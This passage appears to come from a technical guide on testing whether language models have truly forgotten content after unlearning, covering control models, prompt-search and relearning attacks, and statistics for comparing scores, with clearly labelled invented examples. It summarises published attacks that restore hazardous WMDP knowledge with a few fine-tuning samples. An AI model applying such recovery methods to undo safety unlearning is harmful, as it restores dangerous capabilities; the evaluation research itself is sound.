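The fresh search matters because a prompt tuned to one set of weights may fail on another for reasons unrelated to memory. If the tester only copied the unlearned model's prompt to the control, the control's score could be too low and the excess too high. Transferring prompts in both directions then helps to show why the scores rose. Here are two invented cases, with scores as percentages of correct answers:

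| Prompt | Case A: unlearned model | Case A: control | Case B: unlearned model | Case B: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Found on the unlearned model | 52 | 33 | 52 | 50 |
| Found on the control | 45 | 34 | 49 | 51 |

The attack raises the unlearned model's score from 30 to 52 in both cases. With each model's own prompt, the unlearned model scores 18 points higher than the model that never saw the content in case A, and 1 point higher in case B.

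In case A, the prompt found by searching on the control raises the unlearned model's score by 15 points but the control's by only 5. The search didn't use the unlearned model, so the prompt can't contain anything from that model's weights. If the two models are otherwise equally capable, the unlearned model most likely retains some of the answers. If the prompt had failed on the unlearned model, that would not have ruled out retained answers, because prompts often don't transfer between models.

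In case B, the unlearned model's prompt raises the control's score by 21 points. The prompt may contain answers, or it may help any model with this kind of question. In either case, the control gains almost as much as the unlearned model, so the attack has revealed hardly any remaining knowledge.

Giving both models the same number of search steps may still not make the comparison fair, because unlearning can slow the search. The tester should plot each model's score against the number of steps and continue until both curves level off. If the unlearned model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, a score only slightly above that of the model that never saw the content may just mean that the search stopped too early.

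## Comparing how fast the models relearn

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the forgotten content returns. A model that still has part of the content in its weights should need less training than a control model that never saw it. But any language model can learn a text with enough training, so the content's return is weak evidence that the model had retained it unless the tester also knows how quickly the control learns it.

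The right measure to compare depends on the training text. If both models train on the forget set, both will eventually learn it, and only their speed can differ. For example, the unlearned model might answer 80% of the questions correctly after 20 training steps and the control after 100. If a model could not infer the tested answers from the training text, the control's score should hardly change, and the tester can compare the two models' final scores.

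The unlearned model and the control need the same text in the same order, the same number of steps and the same kind of fine-tuning. A learning rate that suits the control may be too low to change the unlearned model, or high enough to wreck it. The tester should therefore try the same list of rates on both models and keep the best rate for each, judged on questions left out of the final score. The base model should go through the same training, since its score may change too.

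### What a few samples bring back

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied Zephyr after unlearning with RMU, which disturbs a model's internal activity when a prompt involves hazardous material. Unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Training it for only 15 steps on five samples from the forget set raised its accuracy to 62.4%.

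Feng and colleagues mistakenly cite the 62.4% as the effect of five samples from the retain set. The mistake changes little, because ten retain-set samples raised the accuracy to 61.6%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three versions of Zephyr.

| Training method | Before further training | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
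| Negative preference optimization | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Safety training (refusals) | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

The samples can't have taught the model the answers. A rise of 32.5 points means about 414 more correct answers, but the five samples contain at most 5,120 tokens. The retain set covers general biology without the hazardous material, so it should contain hardly any of the answers.

The last row, a copy of Zephyr that Łucki and colleagues trained to refuse hazardous questions, is a check on the test itself. Nobody expects refusal training to delete what a model knows, and this model's score came back after a few samples, so the test can detect hidden knowledge. The RMU model recovered at least as well.

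Łucki and colleagues accept that any model can relearn through further training, but say that in their study this happens at a "disproportionately fast rate". They had no model that never saw the hazardous documents. To say what rate would be proportionate, they would have needed to train such a model on the same samples as a control.

Such a control would have learned ordinary biology, and might answer 50% of the questions correctly after the same training. In that case, about 20 of the 32.5 recovered points would be ordinary biology that RMU had blocked along with the hazardous knowledge, and only about 12 would depend on the hazardous documents. The conclusion about RMU would hardly change, because the normalised excess would still be (62.4 − 50)/(64.4 − 50), or 0.86, if further training left the original model's score at 64.4%. The conclusion would be in doubt only if the control also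 scored close to 64.4%, and then the questions would be a poor test of hazardous knowledge.

### Learning from questions about other authors

Training a model on one set of questions can raise its score on another set even if it knew nothing about either beforehand. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each invented author, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about the invented authors, but its accuracy on the questions left out of training still improved significantly.

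Facts about one invented author don't help answer questions about another, so the model must have learned something that helps with the questions in general. Feng and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and don't identify it. The model may have learned to answer with a letter. Or it may have learned that correct options tend to be longer or more specific than wrong ones, or that an author's name usually fits the birthplace. Even a crude shortcut can matter, because a model that learns to rule out two of four options and guesses between the others raises its score from 25% to 50%.

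An unlearned model can learn the same shortcut. If its score rises from 30% to 50% after training on questions about retained authors, a tester without a control might report that the forgotten knowledge had returned. If the control makes the same gain, the shortcut is enough to explain the gain. The tester can look for patterns in the options by showing a model the four options without the question. If the model does better than chance, the options contain clues to the answer. As in a prompt search, all ten questions about an author should go in the training set or all ten in the test set.

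The format of the retraining text can also affect how fast a model relearns. Feng and colleagues had one model unlearn hazardous biology from multiple-choice questions and another from continuous text, then retrained each on retained material in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer samples when the format matched the one used in unlearning. A control has no unlearning format to match, so the tester should try both formats on both models. A single format may speed up relearning only in the unlearned model.

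The scoring format can also change the conclusion. The retrained models tended to reach the original model's accuracy when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as the answer, but they did not see the same recovery when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly after negative preference optimization. As with prompt attacks, the tester needs the control's score in each format to interpret the difference.

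### Testing facts that the training leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. The number of steps a model needs to recover its accuracy doesn't show whether the information was hidden or had to be learned again. They instead train the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others.

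They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, a model that had fully forgotten it should still have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards, the information is gone when

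I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity says about the other. A control whose training data gives no clue to the founding date meets this condition automatically. The definition only works for questions whose answers nobody could guess.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. They make the model unlearn all the facts, then train it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). They repeat this with a different fifth and average the two results. If accuracy on the held-out questions is high, the answers must have been in the weights.

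They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They used three sets of facts: the dates of twentieth-century events, facts from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and facts from a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The unlearning used plain text, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. They measured success with a *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught questions after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of facts, as long as the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

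Even when RMU was strengthened on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, the attack still recovered much of the forgotten material.

This design removes the need to know how fast a control learns the forget set, because the attack doesn't train on the tested facts. But Deeb and Roger say the measurement is valid only if training on one part of the facts doesn't raise the score on the other part in a model that had seen neither. They checked this directly on a fourth dataset, which pairs random names with random birth years. When they ran the attack on Llama before it had trained on any of these birth years, the highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%.

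That figure corresponds to 49 correct answers out of 157, compared with about 39 expected from guessing among four options. It is the best result from six learning rates and six passes over the data, so luck can explain most or all of the difference. The attack therefore doesn't produce birthdays that a model never learned.

They also built a model that certainly still contained the birthdays. They trained only the first half of its layers until it got 98% of the birthdays right, then froze those layers and applied the unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%. Together with the 31.2%, this shows that the attack can distinguish a model that still contains hidden birthdays from one that never learned them.

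The other three datasets have no such check. Llama had learned much of that material in pretraining, so a control would have to be a new model pretrained without it. A shortcut is also more likely with these datasets. A model that doesn't know when two countries signed a treaty may still know which war the treaty ended, and training on 628 other dates could make it better at working out the date from such clues.

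The recovery rate doesn't subtract the score that a model which never saw the content would reach after the same training. Suppose that after the training the original model scores 70%, the unlearned model 62% and a control 40%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%, but the control would have a rate of 57% despite having nothing to recover. The normalised excess is (62 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 0.73, which is still a clear failure of unlearning, though a less extreme one.

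The same correction applies to the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught Llama the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model gets nearly all the birthdays right, a control scoring 31.2% would have a recovery rate of about 31%. Those two methods may therefore have removed nearly everything this attack could recover. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on facts from pretraining. Their evidence suggests this, but the birthdays differ from the other facts in more ways than when the model learned them.

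A low score after the attack is weaker evidence that a model has forgotten than a high score is that it hasn't. If the facts remain hidden in different parts of the network, training on some of them may not bring back the others, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't measure whether a model has forgotten how to program. Almost any training on programming would teach the model some of what the test covers.

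### Training text that has nothing to teach

If the training text contains no information about the tested content, any recovery must have another source. The BLUR benchmark paper reported that unlearned models recover more when the training text is closer in topic to what they forgot. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. Each model in BLUR trained for one pass over its text, but the texts differed in length, so some models trained for more steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

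They repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for every text, measured recovery at each step and kept the highest value. Closely related text then lost most of its advantage. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler led to about as much recovery as descriptions of the characters.

A higher score after training on filler doesn't prove that the model remembered Harry Potter, even though the filler can't have taught it about the books. The score measures the overlap between a model's answers and those of the original model. If unlearning left a model writing nonsense and a few training steps restored normal sentences, the overlap would rise even if the model remembered nothing about the books. On TOFU, a model that had never trained on the fictitious authors scored 0.36 on a similar measure. A control model trained on the same filler would show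 how much overlap ordinary sentences produce. Taking the highest score reached during training can also inflate the result, so the tester should use the control's highest score too.

Their experiment on TOFU is more convincing. The model had to give the full names of forgotten authors, such as one born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and an answer counted only if it contained the exact name. One training set contained other questions about the same authors. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions. Training on the second set consistently restored the names better. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, while a few steps on the second brought forgotten names back.

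Yoon and colleagues report no results for a retrained model here and assume that it wouldn't recover the names. This assumption is safe for the name questions, which come from the retain set. TOFU's control has already trained on them, and training on them again can't teach it that the author from Kuwait City is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. It might guess part of the name but would rarely get all of it. The assumption is less safe for the other training set, which includes the sentence that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A control that learned this sentence could answer the test question, so a success with that set would have had to be compared with a control's result.

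The unlearning seems to have been partly tied to the form of the question, and a little training on that form undid it. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that recovery takes fewer samples when the formats match. Yoon and colleagues therefore reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which makes this kind of recovery much weaker. We can't tell from their experiments whether the rewording removes more of the information or only removes an easy way to recover it.

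### Comparing the gains

The invented numbers below show how to read a relearning test with a control. A developer has made a model unlearn 800 facts that are unrelated to one another. The tester trains the base model, the unlearned model and the control on 600 of these facts, then asks each model about the other 200. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training steps | Base model | Unlearned model | Control | Excess over control |
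|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 27 | 31 | −4 |
| 20 | 74 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| 100 | 75 | 62 | 39 | 23 |
| 400 | 75 | 63 | 39 | 24 |

Before the training, the unlearned model appears to have forgotten slightly too much. By the end, it has gained 36 points and the control 8. The control's gain comes from learning how to deal with the questions, since it never saw the 200 tested facts. The difference between the gains is 28 points, which is also the change in the excess:

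(U₄₀₀ − U₀) − (C₄₀₀ − C₀) = (U₄₀₀ − C₄₀₀) − (U₀ − C₀) = 24 − (−4) = 28

The excess after training, 24 points, is the better measure of what the model still knows. The other 4 points only bring the unlearned model up to the control's starting level, and the unlearned model may have started lower because unlearning damaged its ability to guess. The normalised excess is 24/(75 − 39), or 0.67, so about two thirds of the detectable knowledge remains. Without the control, the tester would have divided 63 by 75 and reported 84%.

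If the control had instead reached 60%, the final excess would be 3 points, and most of the unlearned model's gain could be explained without assuming that it had retained the content. With 200 questions, chance alone can easily produce a 3-point difference.

The gain in accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a model resists relearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Deeb and Roger's test on newer methods, using Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 43.3% for one version of RMU, a gain of 11.6 points, and from 20.2% to 37.2% for a version of another method, MLP Breaking, a gain of 17.0. The RMU version resisted better if judged by the gain, but it ended up answering more of the hazardous questions correctly. The MLP Breaking version's gain was larger partly because it started below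 chance.

### When the unlearned model learns more slowly

A model with no trace of the forget set should relearn it at about the same speed as a control model that never saw it. If it relearns more slowly, the unlearning has changed something else, and the slowness doesn't show that the information is gone.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found unlearned models on both sides of the control. They worked with small image generators. One had trained on handwritten digits and had to forget the digit 1, and the other had trained on photographs of faces and had to forget male ones. They then trained each unlearned model on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, did the same with a model retrained on the retain set alone, and counted how many of 128 generated images a classifier assigned to the forgotten class. Their measure is a ratio of gains:

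|p₅₀ − p₀| / |c₅₀ − c₀|

where p is the share of forgotten-class images from the unlearned model, c is the share from the control, and the numbers are training steps.

For faces, the published ratios were between 1.33 and 1.53, so every unlearned model relearned faster than the control. These ratios are consistent with a control that gained 70 images and unlearned models that gained between 93 and 107. For digits, the published ratios were between 0.26 and 0.29 for the four methods that left the images looking normal. These are consistent with a control that gained 111 images of the digit 1 out of 128, while those four models gained about 30.

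Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models really forgot the digit but still contain information about the male faces. The conclusion about faces is reasonable, though each figure comes from a single run and all the ratios use the same control. If that control learned unusually slowly, every ratio would be too high. The conclusion about digits doesn't follow, because real forgetting should give a ratio near 1, and a model that gains about a quarter as much as the control has become harder to train.

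Gradient ascent had a ratio of exactly zero on digits, the best possible result if slower relearning is better, but this was because it had ruined the generator. The model could no longer draw any digit, including 1, and 50 steps weren't enough to repair it. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, it scored 612.3, compared with 20.7 for the original model.

Other methods slow relearning down on purpose. Xiao and colleagues looked at the patterns of activity inside a model and found that a few directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. Their method, which they call minor component unlearning, works along the remaining directions instead. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of a change that T relearning steps reverse:

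share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the amount of variation along the direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variation of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second, and reaching 90% there would take 100 times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training may not fully reverse changes along the minor directions, because the updates from different examples tend to cancel out.

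The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. After ordinary RMU, relearning raised the score from 28.7% to 54.6%. After the strongest combination of methods, relearning raised it only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge. But the formula describes how quickly training undoes a change, whether or not the facts are still in the weights. A control model trained without the hazardous material might reach 45% after the same additional training by applying what it knows about computers. If so, missing documents alone could not explain a score as low as 31.6%, and the method would be blocking ordinary knowledge as well. A developer worried about misuse might be happy with that, provided the block survives longer training.

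To help separate these explanations, the tester also teaches both models facts of the same kind that neither has seen. The table uses invented numbers to show how many training steps each model needs to answer 80% of the questions correctly.

| Model | Forgotten facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 100 | 100 |
| Unlearned, with facts left in the weights | 20 | 100 |
| Damaged, with nothing left | 300 | 300 |
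| Damaged, with facts left in the weights | 100 | 300 |
| Resistant to relearning | 300 | 100 |

The damaged model that still has the facts in its weights relearns them in 100 steps, the same as the control, so a tester who measured only that would not notice that it had kept them. But it takes three times as long to learn new facts, which shows that it already knew the old ones. The damaged model that has lost the facts is equally slow to learn old and new ones.

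The resistant model learns new facts at normal speed and is slow only with the forgotten ones. This slowness doesn't show whether the model still contains the forgotten facts, but it does show that the unlearning left a detectable trace, which alone counts as a failure in a privacy test.

If a model resists fine-tuning, the tester has to try harder to find out what it still contains. Deeb and Roger did this with a model protected by RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning can't easily restore them. They tried many more learning rates and training lengths than in their other experiments, and recovered as much accuracy on questions left out of the fine-tuning as they got by fine-tuning the original model. With a shorter search, they could have wrongly concluded that the protected model had forgotten the material. When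 a resistant model doesn't recover, the tester should therefore report how many steps, learning rates and training texts the search covered, and run the same search on the control.

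## A complete assessment worked through with numbers

The following case and all its scores are invented. A novelist objects to a company training its language model on her book, so the company alters the model to forget the book. The company claims that the model now answers questions about the book roughly as well as a model that never trained on it.

A tester writes 400 questions, each about a different event in the novel. The tester then removes the novel from the original training data, searches the rest for surviving copies, and trains a control on it. Before seeing any scores, the tester decides that the attack is the main test and that an excess of up to 5 points in either direction is acceptable. The unlearned model and the control score about the same on questions about another novel, which none of the models saw. The tester then runs the same attack on all three models, with a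 new prompt search for each.

| Test | Base model | Unlearned model | Control | Excess | Normalised excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88% | 12% | 9% | 3 points | 3/79 = 0.04 |
| Attack | 90% | 41% | 33% | 8 points | 8/57 = 0.14 |

After accounting for the control, the best estimate is that about 14% of the detectable knowledge remains. Without a control, the tester would see the attack raise the unlearned model's score from 12% to 41%, divide 41 by 90, and report that 46% remains. That figure is misleading because the same division gives 37% for the control, which never saw the book. The attack raised the control's score by 24 points, nearly as much as the 29-point rise in the unlearned model's score.

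### How uncertain is an excess of 8 points?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the similar questions that someone could have asked. Another 400 questions about the same novel would have given a slightly different excess. If U and C are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of questions, the approximate 95% interval is

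(U − C) ± 1.96 × √[U(1 − U)/n + C(1 − C)/n]

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in the excess. Here it is 3.4 points, so the interval runs from 1.3 to 14.7 points. Dividing both ends by 57 gives a rough range of 2% to 26% for the normalised excess.

This formula would suit two models that answered different questions. Both models answered the same 400, so the tester can compare them question by question:

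| | Control right | Control wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model right | 100 | 64 |
| Unlearned model wrong | 32 | 204 |

On 304 questions, the models were both right or both wrong, so the excess comes entirely from the other 96. It is (64 − 32)/400, which is again 8 points. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only the unlearned model and only the control got right, the paired standard error is

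√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n}

This comes to 2.4 points, which narrows the interval to 3.3–12.7 points. Pairing helps because some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in TOFU does not use this pairing.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test for the same reason. The test uses only the questions on which the models disagree, and its p-value is the probability that chance would split them at least as unevenly as observed. For a split of 64 to 32, the p-value is about 0.001.

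Pairing doesn't correct for dependence between questions. Suppose the tester had written five questions about each of 80 scenes. A model that remembers a scene may get all five right, so the 400 questions would provide less information than 400 independent ones. If the question-by-question differences within a scene had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. The interval would then run from 1.6 to 14.4 points, losing nearly all the precision gained by pairing.

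The effect can be larger than this. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks 30 questions in six wordings each and treats the result as 30 independent units, not 180. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes paired and grouped intervals.

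### Luck in training

All these intervals treat the two models as fixed. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning* used one training seed and notes that resampling the questions doesn't measure how much the results would vary across training seeds.

In the invented case, the tester trains four more controls with different random seeds. Under the attack, the five controls score 31%, 32%, 33%, 33% and 36%. The average is still 33%, but a tester with only one of these controls could have reported an excess as low as 5 points or as high as 10.

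The tester can also use the controls to run what Kaplan calls a *null test*, a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. Kaplan compares two samples of answers from the same model. Here the tester can substitute the highest-scoring control for the unlearned model and compare it with the average of the other four. It scores nearly 4 points higher, although it never saw the book.

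The standard deviation of the five scores is about 2 points. The unlearned model had luck in its training too, so even after perfect unlearning it would score like one more control and might land 2 or 3 points from the average. With k controls, the standard error becomes

√(2.4² + 2² + 2²/k)

The interval is 0.7 to 15.3 points with one control and 1.6 to 14.4 with five. Both exclude zero, but only narrowly. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, and if the true standard deviation were 4 points, the interval would run from −1.8 to 17.8 and chance could explain the whole excess.

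A claim about the unlearning method, as opposed to this one model, needs several base models as well. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained 75 image classifiers for each task and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. If I is the number of base models and J the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

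(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)

where σ²_train is the variance due to the base model and σ²_unlearn is the variance due to the unlearning run. More unlearning runs shrink only the last term. For one method, UNSIR, the average variances of the forget-set accuracy were 38.6 and 22.9. Unlearning one base model ten times would therefore leave a standard error of 6.4 points, while unlearning ten base models once each would reduce it to 2.5.

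Lanyon and colleagues found that retrained models usually varied less than this. They also found that fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU takes about ten minutes, so there is little reason to use a single seed for fine-tuned content. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) trains equal numbers of unlearned and control models and compares the whole spread of their outputs on each example.

### When can a tester say that the model has forgotten?

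Without the attack, the excess was 3 points, with an unpaired interval from −1.2 to 7.2. The difference is not significant on an ordinary test, but the data are also compatible with an excess of 7 points, so the company would be wrong to present this result as proof of forgetting.

*Equivalence testing* starts from the assumption that the model has not forgotten. The tester sets the largest acceptable excess in advance, here 5 points, and claims forgetting only if the whole 95% interval lies between −5 and 5. This is slightly stricter than the usual version, called two one-sided tests, which uses a 90% interval for a 5% error rate.

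The margin has to be above zero because even good controls differ from one another. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports that a sensitive test could distinguish a retrained model from models retrained on the same data with a different batch size or half as many steps. It proposes asking instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original, but that test is too lenient for most claims. Judged by scores alone, the unlearned model in this case would pass easily, since 41 is much closer to 33 than to 90, and so would a model that kept 40% of the detectable knowledge.

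The following table uses a margin of 5 points. The last three intervals are further invented examples.

| 95% interval for the excess | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|
| 1.6 to 14.4 (attack, five controls) | Some information remains |
| −1.2 to 7.2 (no attack) | Neither forgetting nor remaining information |
| −3 to 3 | The model has forgotten, within the margin |
| 1 to 4 | Some information remains, but less than the margin |
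| 6 to 12 | More information remains than is acceptable |

On the main test, the tester can therefore say that the unlearned model still has some information about the book, but not that the model has forgotten it. The interval also includes values below 5, so the tester can't say that the excess is larger than the company's limit.

Researchers sometimes misread a failed equivalence test as evidence of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearned models with the original instruction-tuned ones on the retain set, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No comparison met the criterion, and the paper says that equivalence is "rejected", but the tests had only failed to show equivalence. In one comparison, the scores were 1.0 and 0.979, a difference well inside the margin. The paper also says that some of its samples were too small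 to be informative.

Passing an equivalence test can also mean little if the comparison leaves out the control, a model retrained without the forgotten content. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an unlearning method for image classifiers. It measured how often the forgotten class could still be recognised from a model's internal activity. The three versions scored 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6%, so they were equivalent within 5 points. The retrained model scored 41.5%, so all three versions had failed about equally.

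Habbati and colleagues chose their margin partly because scores varied by 3 to 4 points between seeds. This makes sense for comparing methods, but it would allow a wider margin in a noisier experiment. For a deletion claim, the margin should depend on how much harm the remaining information could do. Five points here means 20 questions out of 400, which might be tolerable for a novel's plot but not for medical records.

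### How many questions would settle it?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference d:

n = (1.96 + z)² × v/d²

Here v is the variance of the question-by-question difference, 0.234, and z depends on how often the test should succeed. For an 80% chance of success, z is 0.84. If the true excess is 8 points, showing that it is above 5 requires detecting a 3-point difference, which takes about 2,040 questions. If the true excess is zero, showing that it lies between −5 and 5 points takes about 980 questions. This second calculation uses a z of 1.28 because both ends of the interval have to stay inside the margin.

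With 400 questions, a perfectly unlearned model would have passed the equivalence test only about one time in ten, so the test was unlikely to confirm the company's claim even if it was true. The tester should have calculated this before starting.

Both estimates leave out random variation between training runs, which extra questions can't reduce. With one unlearned model and five controls, this variation alone makes the excess uncertain by 4.3 points in either direction, which nearly fills a 5-point margin. With 2,000 questions, the company would need to train and unlearn about seven models, and the tester would need seven controls, for an 80% chance of confirming that the method works.

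A novel may not contain 2,000 separate facts to ask about. If the models draw their answers at random, the tester can instead sample several answers to each question and average the scores. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Reading a score of zero

The tester also checks whether the model can still recite the book by prompting it with the openings of 145 passages chosen at random. The base model completes 29 of them word for word, while the unlearned model and the control complete none.

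The usual formula gives a standard error of zero here, as if the result were certain. A bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate their spread, fails in the same way because it can only draw more zeros. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use an exact limit instead. If the true success rate is q, the chance of no successes in N independent attempts is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 2.5% gives the upper end of a 95% interval:

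q = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

For 145 passages, the limit is 2.5%. If the novel has 4,000 such passages, the model might still be able to recite about 100 of them. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 368 passages with no successes. A one-sided limit replaces 0.025 with 0.05 and gives 2.0% for 145 passages, so the tester should state which limit they used.

Repeated attempts on the same passage don't count as new passages. If the tester samples 100 continuations of each opening, N is still 145, and the result applies to 100 attempts per passage.

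### If the scores had been different

Each row changes one or two of the scores under the attack.

| Change | Base model | Unlearned model | Control | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control as high as the base model | 90% | 88% | 89% | −1 |
| Unlearned model below the control | 90% | 20% | 33% | −13 |
| Contaminated control | 90% | 41% | 40% | 1 |

When the control scores 89%, the tester should first suspect that it was trained on the book. If it wasn't, the questions can be answered from reviews, general knowledge or the attack itself. An excess near zero then doesn't show whether the tested model has forgotten the book, but the tester can still report that removing the book wouldn't stop a model from answering these questions.

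Habbati and colleagues had a related problem with a harder set of pictures. Their retrained model scored 25.5% and their unlearned models scored between 25.5% and 27.4%, but an untrained network scored 22.4%. They don't treat this as successful unlearning, because the test barely separated a trained network from an untrained one.

When the unlearned model scores 20% and the control 33%, the model has over-forgotten. It would pass a copyright test, which sets only an upper limit, but fail a privacy test. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this precise for models of materials, where raising the error on deleted data above the retrained model's level counts against the tolerance ε. If 33% and 20% were averages over many training runs, ε would have to be at least ln(33/20), about 0.5. The low score doesn't show that the information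 is gone, since the unlearning may have damaged the model or taught it to avoid the right answers.

The contaminated control was trained on enough of the book to learn about a tenth of the answers. That raises its score from 33% to 40% and hides nearly all of the excess. Zhang, Shang and Li measured a similar effect. They identified memorized text by comparing a model's probabilities with those of a reference model. As they exposed the reference model to more of the same text, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.49, which is no better than chance.

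If the unlearned model clearly beats a contaminated control, the tester can still conclude that information remains, and the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. If the two models score about the same, the tester needs a cleaner control before concluding that the unlearned model has forgotten.

### What to disclose

A report on such a comparison should give:

- the exact claim, the main test and the margin, with confirmation that the tester fixed them before seeing the scores;
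- what the control's training data left out, how the tester searched it for copies, and any other differences from the base model;
- the scores of all three models with and without the attack, including the score of every control;
- the number of questions, how they fall into groups, and the answers to each question, so that others can repeat the paired analysis;
- the interval for the excess and the sources of chance it covers;
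- the attack's budget and how many other attacks the tester tried;
- the smallest excess that the test could reliably have detected;
- for a score of zero, the number of independent items and the upper limit.
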